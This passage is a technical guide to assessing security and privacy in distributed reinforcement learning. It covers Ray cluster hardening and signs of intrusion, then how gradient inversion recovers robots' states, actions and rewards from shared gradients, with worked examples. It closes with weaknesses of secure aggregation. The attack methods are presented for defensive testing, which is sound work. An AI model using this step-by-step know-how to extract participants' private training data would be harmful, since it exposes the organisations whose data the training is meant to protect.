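Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024) introduced a tool that uses an outside server to try to connect to a cluster's ports. Even if the tool finds no open ports, one may still be reachable, because a router can forward traffic from a different port number. An "open" result doesn't show whether the service requires a login. The assessor should repeat the test from an ordinary office computer, since PCPJack also spreads within networks. Saglam recommends looking for old Ray versions in easily forgotten places, such as saved machine images and long-running notebooks.

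**Authentication.** Each service should refuse a request that carries no credentials. On Ray, this requires version 2.52.0 or later with token authentication turned on. The token doesn't expire, and Ray stores it in a plain-text file by default, so the assessor also checks who can read that file.

Authentication doesn't separate the users of a cluster from each other. Ray doesn't isolate jobs or limit what each user can do, and its developers recommend separate clusters for work that must stay apart. The three warehouses therefore can't safely join their computers into one Ray cluster, because any site could submit a job that reads another's replay buffer, even though the training procedure sends only gradients.

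**Encryption between nodes.** Without encryption, Ray sends the authentication token in readable form with each web request. An eavesdropper who copies the token and can reach the cluster can submit jobs, and so take full control of the cluster. Ray can encrypt most of its internal messages with TLS, but training libraries often use separate connections to send weights between GPUs. The assessor needs to check those connections too.

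**Serialisation format.** The assessor checks how the receiver decodes each message in the inventory. Any pickled data from outside the trusted group is a fault to fix before going further. Ray relies heavily on a variant of pickle called cloudpickle, so an operator can't simply ban pickle inside the cluster. Outside participants should send plain numbers or text, not pickle, to a separate program that checks the data before passing it on. The assessor should also look up security notices for the exact versions of Ray, the inference server and the reinforcement learning library.

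A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights, often with everything else needed to resume training. Anyone who can read it can copy the policy. If the checkpoint is a Python pickle file, anyone who can replace it can run code on the machine that loads it next. Lumelsky and Elbaz found model weights stored as pickles on some compromised machines. A rollout worker usually needs to read the current weights, but it has no reason to overwrite checkpoints or open the company's archive.

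Logs can contain prompts, rewards and passwords that someone typed into a command. In the 2025 campaign, the attackers also read the error messages in Ray's job history to find out why their programs had failed, then fixed the programs.

If any of these checks finds an open route into the cluster, closing it isn't enough, because someone may already have used it. The job history may show programs that nobody on the team submitted. Ray's own usage figures are less reliable. In one cluster from the 2025 campaign, the dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while a hidden program was using 23.9 gigabytes of their memory, so the operator should measure GPU use outside Ray. The operator should also replace every password and token that the machines could read, and restore the policy from a checkpoint that an intruder couldn't have changed.

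## Testing whether gradients reveal states, actions and rewards

A curious coordinator may be able to work out the warehouses' transitions from the gradients they send it, even if the cluster is closed to intruders.

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced the general method of gradient inversion, a search for data that would have produced the observed gradient. The attacker needs the network's weights and the loss function, and a coordinator has both. The attacker then follows four steps:

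1. Fill a made-up input and label with random numbers.
2. Run them through the network and compute their gradient.
3. Measure the squared distance between that gradient and the observed one.
4. Adjust the made-up data slightly to reduce the distance, and go back to step 2.

In ordinary training the data stays fixed and the weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the data changes.

Zhu and colleagues recovered small photographs, including faces, almost exactly, as well as sentences from BERT, an early language model. Within 30 rounds, the search turned a string of random words into a nearly verbatim copy of a call for conference papers. But the conditions were favourable, because all the networks had random, untrained weights and the team had replaced the image network's ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, with smoother ones. The search needs second derivatives. Batches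 took more rounds than single records because the order of the records doesn't affect the gradient, which gave the search many equivalent solutions. It converged quickly only when the team adjusted one record at a time.

### A gradient worked by hand

For a simple enough network, the attacker can skip the search. Suppose a Q-function has a single layer, with three weights and a bias for each action. For the action that the robot takes,

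Q(s, a) = w · s + b, where w = (0.4, 0.1, 0.2) and b = 0.1

The private transition has the state s = (2, −1, 0.5) and the reward r = 1. The best value in the next state is 0.5, and γ = 0.9. The site computes

- the prediction, Q = 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.9
- the target, y = 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45
- the error, Q − y = −0.55

With the loss ½(Q − y)², the gradient for each weight is the error times the matching number in the state, which gives −0.55 × (2, −1, 0.5) = (−1.1, 0.55, −0.275). The gradient for the bias is the error itself, −0.55.

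The coordinator sees these four numbers in the row for the chosen action. The other rows contain only zeros because the loss doesn't depend on the other actions' values, so the coordinator can identify the action from the non-zero row. Dividing that row's weight entries by its bias entry gives the exact state, (2, −1, 0.5). The coordinator can then compute Q = 0.9 from the weights and subtract the error to get y = 1.45.

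The reward is harder to recover, because every combination with r + 0.9 × (best next value) = 1.45 gives the same gradient. For example, a reward of 0.55 followed by a state worth 1.0 can't be distinguished from the true transition. An attacker who knows that every reward is 0 or 1 has only two combinations left. But knowing the correct next value doesn't identify the next state, because many states could be worth 0.5.

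*SSGD* (2020) gives the division for a single neuron and credits it to Phong and colleagues. The division also works on the first layer of a deeper network if that layer is fully connected and has biases. If a warehouse sent the gradient of a single transition, the coordinator could recover all 11 numbers in the robot's state. Camera images usually go into a convolutional layer, which reuses a small set of weights across the whole picture. Division doesn't recover the image there, so the attacker has to search for it.

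Averaging gradients over a batch hides some of this information. Suppose the batch has a second transition with the same action, the state (1, 1, 1) and an error of −0.45. Division now gives 0.55 × (2, −1, 0.5) + 0.45 × (1, 1, 1) = (1.55, −0.1, 0.725), which matches neither state. But if the second transition used a different action, its gradient would be in a different row, and the attacker could recover both states exactly.

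### Reading a policy gradient

In cell 2, the corridor robot goes right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. Suppose its policy is also a single layer, followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. The entry for an action's bias in ∇ log π(a|s) is 1 − π for the action taken and −π for any other. The update multiplies this by the advantage. Going right with an advantage of 0.3 gives 0.3 × (0.4, −0.4) = (0.12, −0.12) for the right and left biases. Going left with an advantage of −0.2 gives −0.2 × (−0.6, 0.6), which is also (0.12, −0.12). The attacker can still find the state by division, but can't tell which way the robot went without knowing the sign of the advantage.

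With three or more actions, this ambiguity disappears. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the robot takes the first action with an advantage of 0.4, the entries are 0.2, −0.12 and −0.08. The entry for the action taken is always the largest in size, because it equals the combined size of all the others. The attacker can also divide 0.2 by 1 − 0.5 to recover the advantage.

*iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) shows how to read the correct label from the gradient of an ordinary classifier. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (Bhujel, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the action can be read in a similar way from the gradient of the policy's last layer alone, unless the advantage is zero or the policy was certain to choose that action. Many trainers also add a term that rewards the policy for staying unpredictable,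 and this term can hide the action if it is large enough.

In *Privacy Risks in Reinforcement Learning for Household Robots*, Li, Ding and Zhao (2023) tested both kinds of gradient on simulated robots in 120 room layouts. Each state combined a colour image, a depth image and the position of a target object. They identified the action from single-sample gradients in all 240 cases. For Q-learning, they recovered the target y with an average error of about 1%. They note that an attacker can recover the reward only through this target, as in the hand-worked case.

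The recovered images were rougher. Researchers often score such images by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels, where higher is better. At 20 dB, a typical pixel is off by about a tenth of the full brightness range. The colour images that Li and colleagues recovered averaged 21 dB for Q-learning, which was enough to recognise a room's layout, and 17 dB for the policy gradient.

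### Ruling out impossible transitions

*Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, 2025) focuses on *pseudo-solutions*, which are transitions that fit the gradient but couldn't have happened. In the corridor, for example, a search might return a jump from cell 1 straight to cell 4. The paper describes itself as the first study of data reconstruction in federated reinforcement learning, although Li and colleagues had presented their attack as a threat to federated robots two years earlier.

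Their Regularization Gradient Inversion Attack (RGIA) searches for a state, action, reward and next state all at once. It minimises the distance between the gradients, as Zhu and colleagues did, plus three weighted penalties:

- The state penalty is the squared distance between the guessed state and the average state.
- The reward penalty is zero if the guessed reward lies within a known range, and otherwise the square of the amount by which it falls outside.
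- The dynamics penalty is the squared distance between the guessed next state and the prediction of a *transition model*, which the attacker has trained to predict the next state from a state and an action.

The attacker needs some real transitions to estimate the average state and train the model. He and Anle give the attacker 0.3% of the training data, or about 3,000 of a million transitions. More data brought little improvement. With only 500 transitions, the estimated average was so far off that the attack did worse than with no state penalty. *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024) classes knowledge of the participants' data distribution as a strong assumption, because participants don't have to reveal it. This assumption may be easy to satisfy in the warehouse example, since a coordinator could run a similar robot in its own building.

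He and Anle's system had three local agents and a coordinator. For Atari games and a car-racing game, where the state is an image, the agents used an actor-critic method like A3C. For four simulated walking robots (Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and HalfCheetah) and FrozenLake, a small grid world, they used BCQ, which learns from stored data. In every case the attacker took the gradients of the value function.

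RGIA generally recovered states and actions better than four attacks that He and Anle adapted from supervised learning, though its reward errors were similar to theirs. All the attacks did very well in FrozenLake. In the submarine game Seaquest, the method of Zhu and colleagues produced a frame that was missing the divers in the real one.

The penalties may matter less than this comparison suggests. In Pong, most of the information already leaked without the state penalty. Adding it to the other two raised the image quality from 40.3 to 46.3 dB and the share of correct actions from 0.85 to 0.93.

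He and Anle also started the search from ten random points for each gradient and measured how far apart the recovered states were. They report that the penalties cut this distance by more than 60%. In their figures, it fell by 62% in Breakout (from 0.284 to 0.108), but by only 55% in Seaquest (from 0.264 to 0.118) and 19% in Ant (from 0.134 to 0.108). Agreement between runs is also weak evidence of accuracy here, because the state penalty pulls every run towards the same average, whether or not the true state is near it.

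Part of the theory is also wrong. The reward in the best solution can fall outside the allowed range, although He and Anle claim to prove that it can't. For example, if the gradient distance were (r − 2)² and the highest allowed reward were 1, minimising the distance plus the penalty, (r − 2)² + (r − 1)², would give r = 1.5. In their own Pong experiment, some recovered rewards were out of range when the penalty's weight was small.

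### Where the recovered next state comes from

Most of the recovered next state must come from the attacker's transition model, because the gradient constrains the next state only through the single number y, and a walking robot's next state has many numbers. Once the attacker has the state and action, the model can predict all of those numbers without using the gradient again.

He and Anle do not measure how close the recovered next state is to the true one. Their "transition error" is the distance between the recovered next state and the model's prediction. This is also the dynamics penalty, so a low value shows that the search satisfied the penalty. If the model is wrong about a slippery floor, the recovered next state will be wrong too, and the transition error will still be low.

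The transition error for Walker2d was only 0.0000016 even with the dynamics penalty turned off. The guessed next state starts as random numbers, and without the penalty only y affects it, so there is no obvious reason for it to end up so close to the model's prediction.

An assessor can treat the recovered states and actions as evidence of a leak, but should treat the next state as a prediction. The prediction may still harm privacy, because an attacker who knows where a robot is and what it did may need only a good model of the building to follow it.

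### How much a larger batch protects

He and Anle tested batches of up to ten transitions on a value network they had already trained:

| Transitions in the batch | Hopper: mean squared state error | Hopper: seconds | Pong: mean squared state error | Pong: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000119 | 16.6 | 0.000008 | 44.2 |
| 3 | 0.0000358 | 17.9 | 0.00027 | 253.3 |
| 5 | 0.0000764 | 30.2 | 0.0010 | 291.9 |
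| 8 | 0.000123 | 61.9 | 0.0071 | 362.1 |
| 10 | 0.000299 | 90.6 | 0.044 | 360.8 |

Hopper's error grew about 250-fold as the batch size rose from one to ten, but even at ten it corresponds to only about 0.017 per number in the state. For Pong, batches larger than three often produced mostly noise. The average error understates these failures because most of a Pong frame is plain background and the ball covers only a few pixels.

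The single-transition result for Hopper isn't surprising. If its value network starts with an ordinary fully connected layer with biases, dividing that layer's weight gradients by its bias gradients would recover the state exactly, without any prior data. Value networks for continuous actions usually take the action as an input, so the same division would reveal the action too.

Batches this small are realistic in some systems, including A3C, and a robot that learns after every step sends a batch of one. Deep Q-learning more often uses batches of 32 or more, and the warehouses average 64 transitions. He and Anle's results don't show that RGIA would work on these larger batches.

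Other attacks can handle larger batches. *SPEAR* (2024) shows how a curious server can recover whole batches exactly from the gradient of a fully connected layer with ReLU units. This gradient is a matrix, the product of two smaller matrices. One contains the layer's inputs, and the other shows how strongly each unit's output affected the loss for each record. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, but a ReLU unit that outputs zero for a record contributes nothing to that record's gradient, so about half the entries in the second matrix should be zero. The attacker looks for the pair with the right pattern of zeros. *SPEAR++* (2025) extends the approach with dictionary learning.

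For SPEAR to work, the batch size must not exceed the layer's number of inputs or its number of units. The warehouse network's first layer has only 11 inputs, so a batch of 64 is too large. Its second layer has 256 inputs and 256 units, so the same batch is small enough. If those units are ReLUs, SPEAR might recover the layer's inputs, and an attacker could then work backwards to the states. The search might still take too long, and SPEAR was designed for supervised learning, so an assessor would need to test it on the network itself.

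A gradient can also expose a single record by chance. If a first-layer ReLU unit is active for only one of the 64 transitions, the others add nothing to its gradient, and dividing the unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives that transition's state exactly. Du and colleagues describe attacks in which a malicious server changes the weights to make this happen more often. They consider these attacks easy to detect, but a site would have to inspect the weights it receives.

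Du and colleagues call gradient inversion in general "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible", because real participants usually make several updates before sending anything, and because the attacks they studied worked only early in training. The objection about several updates applies to much of the evidence here. The one about early training fits the reinforcement learning results less well, since He and Anle's batch tests used a trained value network, and Bhujel and colleagues attacked trained policies.

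### Recovering a sequence of observations

Bhujel and colleagues studied a participant that sends one gradient per step, in order. Successive camera frames show mostly the same room, so earlier gradients help reconstruct later frames. Their attack, TRACE, uses a neural network to turn a sequence of gradients into images and actions. The attacker trains the network beforehand on trajectories from similar environments, using both the gradients and the images.

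TRACE was trained on 108 simulated indoor scenes and tested on 12 others. With sequences of eight steps, it recovered nearly every action and produced images at 18.8 dB. A smaller version reached 12.9 dB when given one gradient at a time, 18.7 dB with eight steps and 20.3 dB with 64. Training the full version took more than ten hours on six high-end GPUs, but the attack then took only 4.5 milliseconds per frame. In the same test, Zhu and colleagues' search took 31 seconds per frame and reached 5.5 dB.

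The attacker's own data strongly affected the quality of the recovered images but not the recovery of actions. With a tenth of the usual training data, TRACE still recovered every action, but image quality fell to 16.3 dB. When the attacker also had some trajectories from the target scenes, image quality rose to as much as 23.8 dB.

TRACE is independent evidence that reinforcement learning gradients leak, but it doesn't replicate He and Anle's results. Bhujel and colleagues cite the earlier paper but don't run its attack. They use policies with image inputs and discrete actions, and they don't try to recover rewards or next states as separate unknowns. There seems to be no published replication of RGIA.

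When the team averaged the gradients of four consecutive steps, TRACE could still recover the last frame at 17 to 18 dB, and with eight steps at 16 dB. TRACE could also estimate how often the robot had taken each action, but for eight steps the estimate was only about 12% closer to the truth than assuming all five actions were equally common. The test used averages of stored gradients, so it doesn't cover shuffled batches or several rounds of local training.

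### Noise, rounding and encryption

He and Anle also added random noise to the gradients. For Hopper with normally distributed noise, the results were:

| Variance of the noise | Share of actions recovered | Mean squared state error | Return of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.81 | 0.000001 | 95.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.78 | 0.00012 | 90.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.63 | 0.0018 | 73.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.21 | about 35 |
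| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 20.3 |

Noise with a variance of 0.001 reduced the *return*, the total reward that the policy collects, by 23%, but the attacker still recovered most of the actions. Enough noise to stop the attack also ruined the policy. However, Hopper's actions are continuous, and He and Anle don't say how close a recovered action had to be to count as correct.

They describe this defence as differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what a participant releases. Adding noise doesn't provide that limit on its own. In the hand-worked case, changing the reward from 1 to 101 would change the error from −0.55 to −100.55 and make the gradient about 183 times as large, so noise that hides the original gradient would barely affect the larger one.

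*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) explains that policy gradients can be arbitrarily large, so the trainer has to *clip* them before adding noise. Clipping shrinks any record's gradient that is longer than a set limit, so the trainer can calibrate the noise to the most one record can contribute. He and Anle report neither a clipping limit nor a privacy budget, so their table shows how one attack performs against noise but doesn't establish a privacy guarantee.

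The amount of noise needed also differs between systems. With noise of variance 0.01, TRACE still recovered 60% of the actions from one type of policy, while RGIA's recovery rate on Hopper was only 10%. When Bhujel and colleagues combined clipping with noise, recovery fell to about 21% for the same policy, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five actions. They didn't measure how well the robots navigated afterwards. They also trained TRACE only on undefended gradients, whereas an attacker who knew about the noise could train on noisy ones.

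Removing or rounding gradient entries has not reliably prevented leaks. Zhu and colleagues found that setting more than 20% of the entries to zero stopped their attack, but TRACE recovered 99.9% of one policy's actions with only 10% of the entries left. Rounding each number to 8 bits had almost no effect on TRACE. In tests by He and Anle, 8-bit rounding did reduce RGIA's accuracy on Hopper, but the policy's return was only 70.3.

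They meant to test *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a coordinator add up encrypted gradients without decrypting them. According to the appendix, they used a simplified scheme that alters the gradient "via additive operations", and they don't say who holds the key. In the main text they call homomorphic encryption "insufficient to perfectly defend against RGIA", but in the appendix they conclude that it defends effectively without hurting the policy.

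The experiment therefore shows only that the search fails when the attacker runs it on scrambled numbers. It doesn't test a real encryption scheme or show what the coordinator could learn from the total after decrypting it.

### Text in language-model gradients

An attacker can use a language model's gradient to learn which words were in a text before trying to reconstruct it. The model's first layer stores a row of numbers for each token, and Zhu and colleagues note that only the rows for tokens in the text receive a gradient. These rows don't show the order of the words.

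Later attacks also recover the order. *TIGER* (2026) is the latest in a line that includes TAG (2021), LAMP (2022) and DAGER (2024). *SOMP* (2026) separates several texts whose gradients have been added together. It uses parts of the gradient to find a small pool of likely tokens, assembles them into candidate sentences with a language model's help, and selects the few candidates whose summed gradients best match the observed one. In 2024, before SOMP and TIGER appeared, Du and colleagues judged that gradient inversion posed only a limited threat to language models.

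These attacks could in principle apply to reinforcement learning with GRPO. Its basic update for a token is the ordinary language-model gradient multiplied by the response's advantage. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero, so that update contains no information about the group's text. How well the attacks work on real GRPO batches needs to be tested.

Gradient inversion is a low priority for most current language-model training because the gradients stay inside the learner, and an eavesdropper can more easily read the responses that the rollout machines send. The risk is greater if several organisations train a model together and exchange gradients to avoid sharing their prompts.

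### A test for the assessor

The assessor needs a gradient computed exactly as a site would compute it, with the real network, loss and batch size. The assessor also needs the transitions used to compute it. These can come from a simulator or a test robot, which avoids exposing private records. The test should cover an early and a late version of the weights.

The first check takes a few minutes. For the warehouses, the assessor divides each first-layer unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient and compares the result with the 64 true states. Any match means that the gradient reveals that state exactly. The assessor also checks which rows of the last layer's gradient are non-zero, because these show which actions occur in the batch.

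The assessor then runs the search on batches of 1, 4, 16 and 64 transitions, with at least ten random starts for each, and keeps the result whose gradient is closest to the observed one, since a real attacker couldn't compare results with the true data. The batch of one is a control. If the search can't recover a single transition, the test program probably has a fault, and a failure at 64 isn't evidence of safety. For networks with ReLU units, the assessor should also try SPEAR.

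The assessor scores the state, action, reward and next state separately, and compares each score with what an attacker could achieve by guessing without the gradient. If the robots go forward 80% of the time, always guessing "forward" is right 80% of the time. The recovered next state has to be closer to the truth than the transition model's prediction. In one of the four-step tests by Bhujel and colleagues, further training improved the attacker's estimates of how often each action occurred, but those estimates were still less accurate than assuming all actions were equally frequent.

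If the sites use a defence, the assessor repeats the test with it turned on and lets the attacker adapt, for instance by training TRACE on noisy gradients. The inventory entry should give the attacks, settings and results, such as "division: exact for 1 transition, no matches for 64; RGIA with 3,000 known transitions: no better than guessing for 64". Changing the network or batch size makes the entry outdated.

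## Testing whether combined gradients and weight updates still leak

The attacks in the last section start from one participant's gradient, but many attackers see less. A coordinator may receive only the sum of the sites' gradients, and a rollout worker may receive only the new weights.

### Masks that cancel

*Secure aggregation* lets a server learn the sum of the participants' updates but no single update. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) designed a version for phones. Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own.

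Suppose warehouses A, B and C have the values 12, 30 and 7 for one gradient entry, after rescaling to whole numbers. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 138 becomes 38 and −130 becomes 70. A and B agree on the mask 45, A and C on 81, and B and C on 56.

| Site | Private value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | + 45 + 81 | 38 |
| B | 30 | − 45 + 56 | 41 |
| C | 7 | − 81 − 56 | 70 |

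The coordinator adds 38 + 41 + 70 = 149, which wraps around to 49, the same as 12 + 30 + 7. It can't learn anything about A's value from the 38 alone, because the random masks make every number from 0 to 99 equally likely. The wrap-around point has to be larger than the largest possible sum of the unmasked values.

A real gradient needs a mask for each of its 69,635 entries, so each pair of warehouses shares a short secret and generates the masks from it. According to Bonawitz and colleagues' formula, each warehouse would send about 13% more data than without masks if it rounded every entry to 16 bits. The warehouses can also mask their transition counts. Each warehouse multiplies its average gradient by its count before masking both, and the coordinator divides the gradient total by the count total.

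If C's connection fails before it sends its 70, the coordinator gets 38 + 41 = 79 instead of 42, because the masks shared with C haven't cancelled. The protocol therefore splits each site's secrets into pieces that the other sites hold, and enough pieces together can rebuild a missing site's masks. But if C was only slow and its 70 arrives after the others have helped rebuild its masks, the coordinator can compute 70 + 81 + 56 = 207, which wraps to C's private value, 7. To prevent this, each site also adds a mask of its own. The others will help rebuild either a site's shared masks or its own mask, but never both.

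*Perfectly-Private Analog Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a protocol for training among organisations that needs every participant to finish. This requirement suits the warehouses because if C dropped out and the round went ahead, the sum would cover only A and B, and either could subtract its own gradient to get the other's.

### What the sum still contains

If each warehouse averages 64 transitions, the combined gradient equals the gradient from a single batch of 192. The coordinator can run the usual gradient inversion attacks on it, though they may work less well. A batch of 192 is still below the limit of 256 that the warehouse network's second layer sets for the SPEAR attack.

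In *Gradient Disaggregation*, Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021) measured how quickly a search against image classifiers degrades as more participants each contribute the gradient of one small photograph. The best recovered image scored 36.5 dB with one participant, 18.8 with two, 13.9 with four and 6.1 with 32. He and Anle attacked reinforcement learning gradients before the server combined them, so their results don't show what a sum would reveal. But if each of three robots sent the gradient of a single transition, the sum would be like a batch of three, and their attack still accurately recovered the states of Hopper, a one-legged robot, at that batch size.

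Secure aggregation also hides which participant a recovered record came from. In Bonawitz and colleagues' phone example, the server might learn that someone typed a particular word, but not who typed it. This protection is weaker for robots, because a recovered camera frame may show whose building it is.

### Subtracting one broadcast from the next

Just as a coordinator can recover a participant's gradient from the weights it returns, anyone who receives two consecutive broadcasts can recover the combined gradient. Under plain gradient descent, it is

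g = (old weights − new weights) / η

The small Q-function from the last section has weights (0.4, 0.1, 0.2) and bias 0.1. Its gradient was (−1.1, 0.55, −0.275) for the weights and −0.55 for the bias. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the new weights are (0.51, 0.045, 0.2275) and the new bias is 0.155. Subtracting the new values from the old ones and dividing by 0.1 recovers the gradient exactly.

An attacker can recover the robot's state without knowing the learning rate. The weights changed by (0.11, −0.055, 0.0275) and the bias by 0.055. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change cancels the learning rate and gives the state, (2, −1, 0.5).

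Whether combined updates leak matters for designs that never send gradients. IMPALA's learner sends every actor the new weights, and an actor that saves two consecutive versions can subtract one from the other to find how the weights changed. If the learner made several updates in between, the difference is their combined effect.

Encrypting the sum doesn't prevent this. *Asymptotically Optimal Secure Aggregation for Wireless Federated Learning with Multiple Servers* (2025) mentions an encryption method that hides even the sum from the server. But the participants still need readable weights for the next round, so they can do the subtraction themselves.

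### Adam and several local steps

Most deep learning uses an adaptive optimiser, commonly Adam, which gives each weight its own step size. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, m, and squared gradient, v. After correcting both averages for starting at zero, it changes the weight by about −η m/√v, where η is the learning rate.

On the first step this is η in the direction opposite to the gradient, whatever the gradient's size. In the example, the weights would change by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the bias by 0.1. Division now gives (1, −1, 1), which has the right signs but the wrong values. The weights for the other actions don't move, so the action still leaks. On later steps those weights may keep moving because of earlier gradients, which makes the action harder to infer.

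Watching more broadcasts doesn't fully solve the attacker's problem, because the broadcasts don't show how the gradients of different weights compare in size. If all of one weight's past gradients had been ten times as large, Adam would have taken almost the same steps. The attacker can still guess some data, simulate the optimiser on it and compare the resulting weight changes with the real ones.

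Someone who can read the optimiser's running averages doesn't have to guess. Adam computes the new average as 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the gradient, at the usual setting, so

g = (new m − 0.9 × old m) / 0.1

Checkpoints for resuming training normally contain these averages, so anyone who can read two checkpoints from consecutive steps can recover the gradient that the optimiser used. The assessor should check who has access to them.

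Other optimisers also mix in past gradients. *Fractional-Order Federated Learning* (2026) proposes one and warns that mixing gives no formal privacy, because a server that knows the algorithm and its settings can rescale the updates into approximate gradients.

If participants take several training steps before sending an update, the weight difference combines gradients from different batches, each computed at slightly different weights. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) reconstructs images from such differences, even after several passes through a participant's data. *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) assumes the attacker knows the number of records and the weights before and after local training. A coordinator normally has all three unless secure aggregation hides them. Both attacks target supervised learning, where the data stays the same during the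 local steps. In reinforcement learning, a robot may collect new transitions between steps, which gives the attacker more unknowns.

### Broadcasts that contain only the changes

Language-model trainers have begun to send only the weights that changed. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the values sent to rollout workers stay the same. This happens because the trainer keeps its weights in 32-bit precision but rounds them to BF16, a 16-bit format, before sending them. A weight of 0.01 must change by about 0.00004 before its BF16 value reliably changes, while a typical update is about 0.000003.

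*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect in five reinforcement learning set-ups with a 30-billion-parameter model. Between 0.6% and 0.7% of the BF16 weights changed per update, compared with over 99% of the weights in the trainer's 32-bit copy. With an 8-bit format, only 0.07% changed.

An attacker who subtracts one BF16 broadcast from another learns which weights crossed a rounding boundary, but doesn't get the gradient. Most weights show no difference, and those that do may have taken many steps to cross. The positions of the changes may still contain information about the batch. But small weights cross boundaries more easily, and Hu and colleagues found that by the tenth update about three-quarters of the changed positions had changed before. Some of the pattern therefore probably comes from the weights rather than the latest data.

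Sending only the weight changes hides nothing from the recipient, who could compute them by subtracting one full broadcast from the next, and it makes theft easier. In a live run over the public internet, Miahi and Belilovsky's updates averaged 108 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the full model. Someone with one stolen copy could therefore keep it current with less than a hundredth of the traffic that sending the full model would take.

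Miahi and Belilovsky also compress the messages between trainers. Each trainer takes several local steps, then sends only the 4% to 5% of changes that are large enough to affect the BF16 weights, saving the rest for later rounds. It sends these changes in full 32-bit precision, which gives an attacker more precise values than a BF16 broadcast does. Both this work and that of Hu and colleagues aim to save bandwidth, and neither reports leakage tests. Nobody seems to have published such a test for these updates in reinforcement learning. TRACE could still recover actions from gradients with most entries removed, so an assessor shouldn't count sparsity as a protection without testing it.

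### Solving for individuals from repeated sums

Secure aggregation protects each round separately. Suppose all three warehouses take part in one round and the coordinator learns that their values sum to 49. If C misses the next round and the other two send the same values again, the sum is 42, so the coordinator can subtract to find C's value, 7. It can also work from the sums of pairs. If A + B = 42, B + C = 37 and A + C = 19, then A is (42 + 19 − 37)/2 = 12. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) uses both patterns as examples.

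Lam and colleagues call this *gradient disaggregation* and show that it can work even if the server doesn't know who took part in each round. They write the observed sums as

G = P × U

where each row of U is one participant's update and each row of G is one round's sum. P is a table of zeros and ones that shows who took part in which round. The server first finds P, by searching for columns of zeros and ones that are consistent with G. It narrows the search with activity records, such as "this phone trained three times in the last ten rounds", which operators collect to monitor performance. Once it has P, finding U is ordinary algebra.

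The attack needs three things:

- a different, partly random subset of participants in each round
- records of how often each participant took part
- updates that stay similar from round to round, which the server can encourage by sending out the same weights each time

In simulations with artificial updates, Lam and colleagues recovered P exactly for up to 1,024 participants. They also trained an image classifier with 100 participants for 200 rounds, with several local steps per round, and recovered P completely in most settings. The settings where recovery failed are more relevant to reinforcement learning. When each participant trained on a random 90% of its 64 images, in batches of eight, the attack recovered only 6% of P after one pass through the data, but 97% after four.

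A robot's data changes more than that, because the robot keeps meeting new situations even if the coordinator stops updating the policy. At best, the attack would then recover each site's average update over many rounds. That average might reveal what kind of building the site has, but it is less likely to reveal a particular transition. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, also consider the attack limited when participants train on random batches.

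If all three warehouses take part every time, every round gives the coordinator the same equation, and it can't separate the sites' updates. Larger systems can't rely on every site taking part in every round. Research by So and colleagues shows that if participants' updates don't change, choosing participants at random lets the server isolate each one's update after a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of participants. They propose putting participants into fixed groups whose members always take part together, so the server can only ever isolate a group's total. This leaves fewer possible combinations of participants in each round, and training may take longer.

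### A server that sends different weights to different sites

A malicious coordinator can isolate one participant's update even when nobody misses a round. Pasquini and colleagues describe a server that sends the real weights to one target and altered weights to everyone else. The altered weights switch off the network's ReLU units, so that they output zero for any input and produce no gradient. If A contributes 12 and B and C contribute 0, the total is A's value. The masks still cancel as designed, but the total contains only one real update, however many participants there are.

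In a less conspicuous version, the server alters the target's network so that a few gradient entries are non-zero only if the batch contains a particular record. For everyone else, it makes only those entries zero. With image classifiers, this detected with about 99% accuracy whether a chosen picture was in a batch of up to 128.

Pasquini and colleagues tested only supervised learning, but the attack depends on the network's units and not on the loss, so it should also work on a Q-network. The cruder version switches off all the hidden units. A warehouse might notice this, because the Q-network would give every state the same action values and a robot using it would repeat one action. A site that trains only on stored transitions wouldn't see this behavior, but it could check for a gradient that is almost entirely zero. The target wouldn't see either sign, because it receives normal weights.

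To compare the weights they received, each site signs a hash (a short fingerprint) of its copy and sends it to the others. The signature stops the coordinator from altering the hash on the way. If the hashes differ, the sites stop before sending their gradients.

**Tying the masks to the weights.** The sites generate their masks partly from the fingerprint, so the masks cancel only if everyone received the same weights. *Flamingo* (2023), a secure aggregation protocol, can do this without extra overhead.

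Adding noise at each site limits what even an isolated update reveals, but it reduces performance. Having the coordinator add the noise after summing doesn't help, because a malicious coordinator can leave it out.

The coordinator can send the same harmful weights to everybody, so matching weights aren't necessarily safe. The two fingerprint checks also don't suit asynchronous training, where participants are supposed to have different versions of the weights. Pasquini and colleagues leave that case as an open problem.

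All of this assumes that the other participants are real. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes how a server can remove the masks by registering fake participants or by giving each real one a list of keys that the server controls. Three warehouses can avoid this by exchanging their keys directly, but a system open to anyone has to rely on an outside authority to vouch for its participants.

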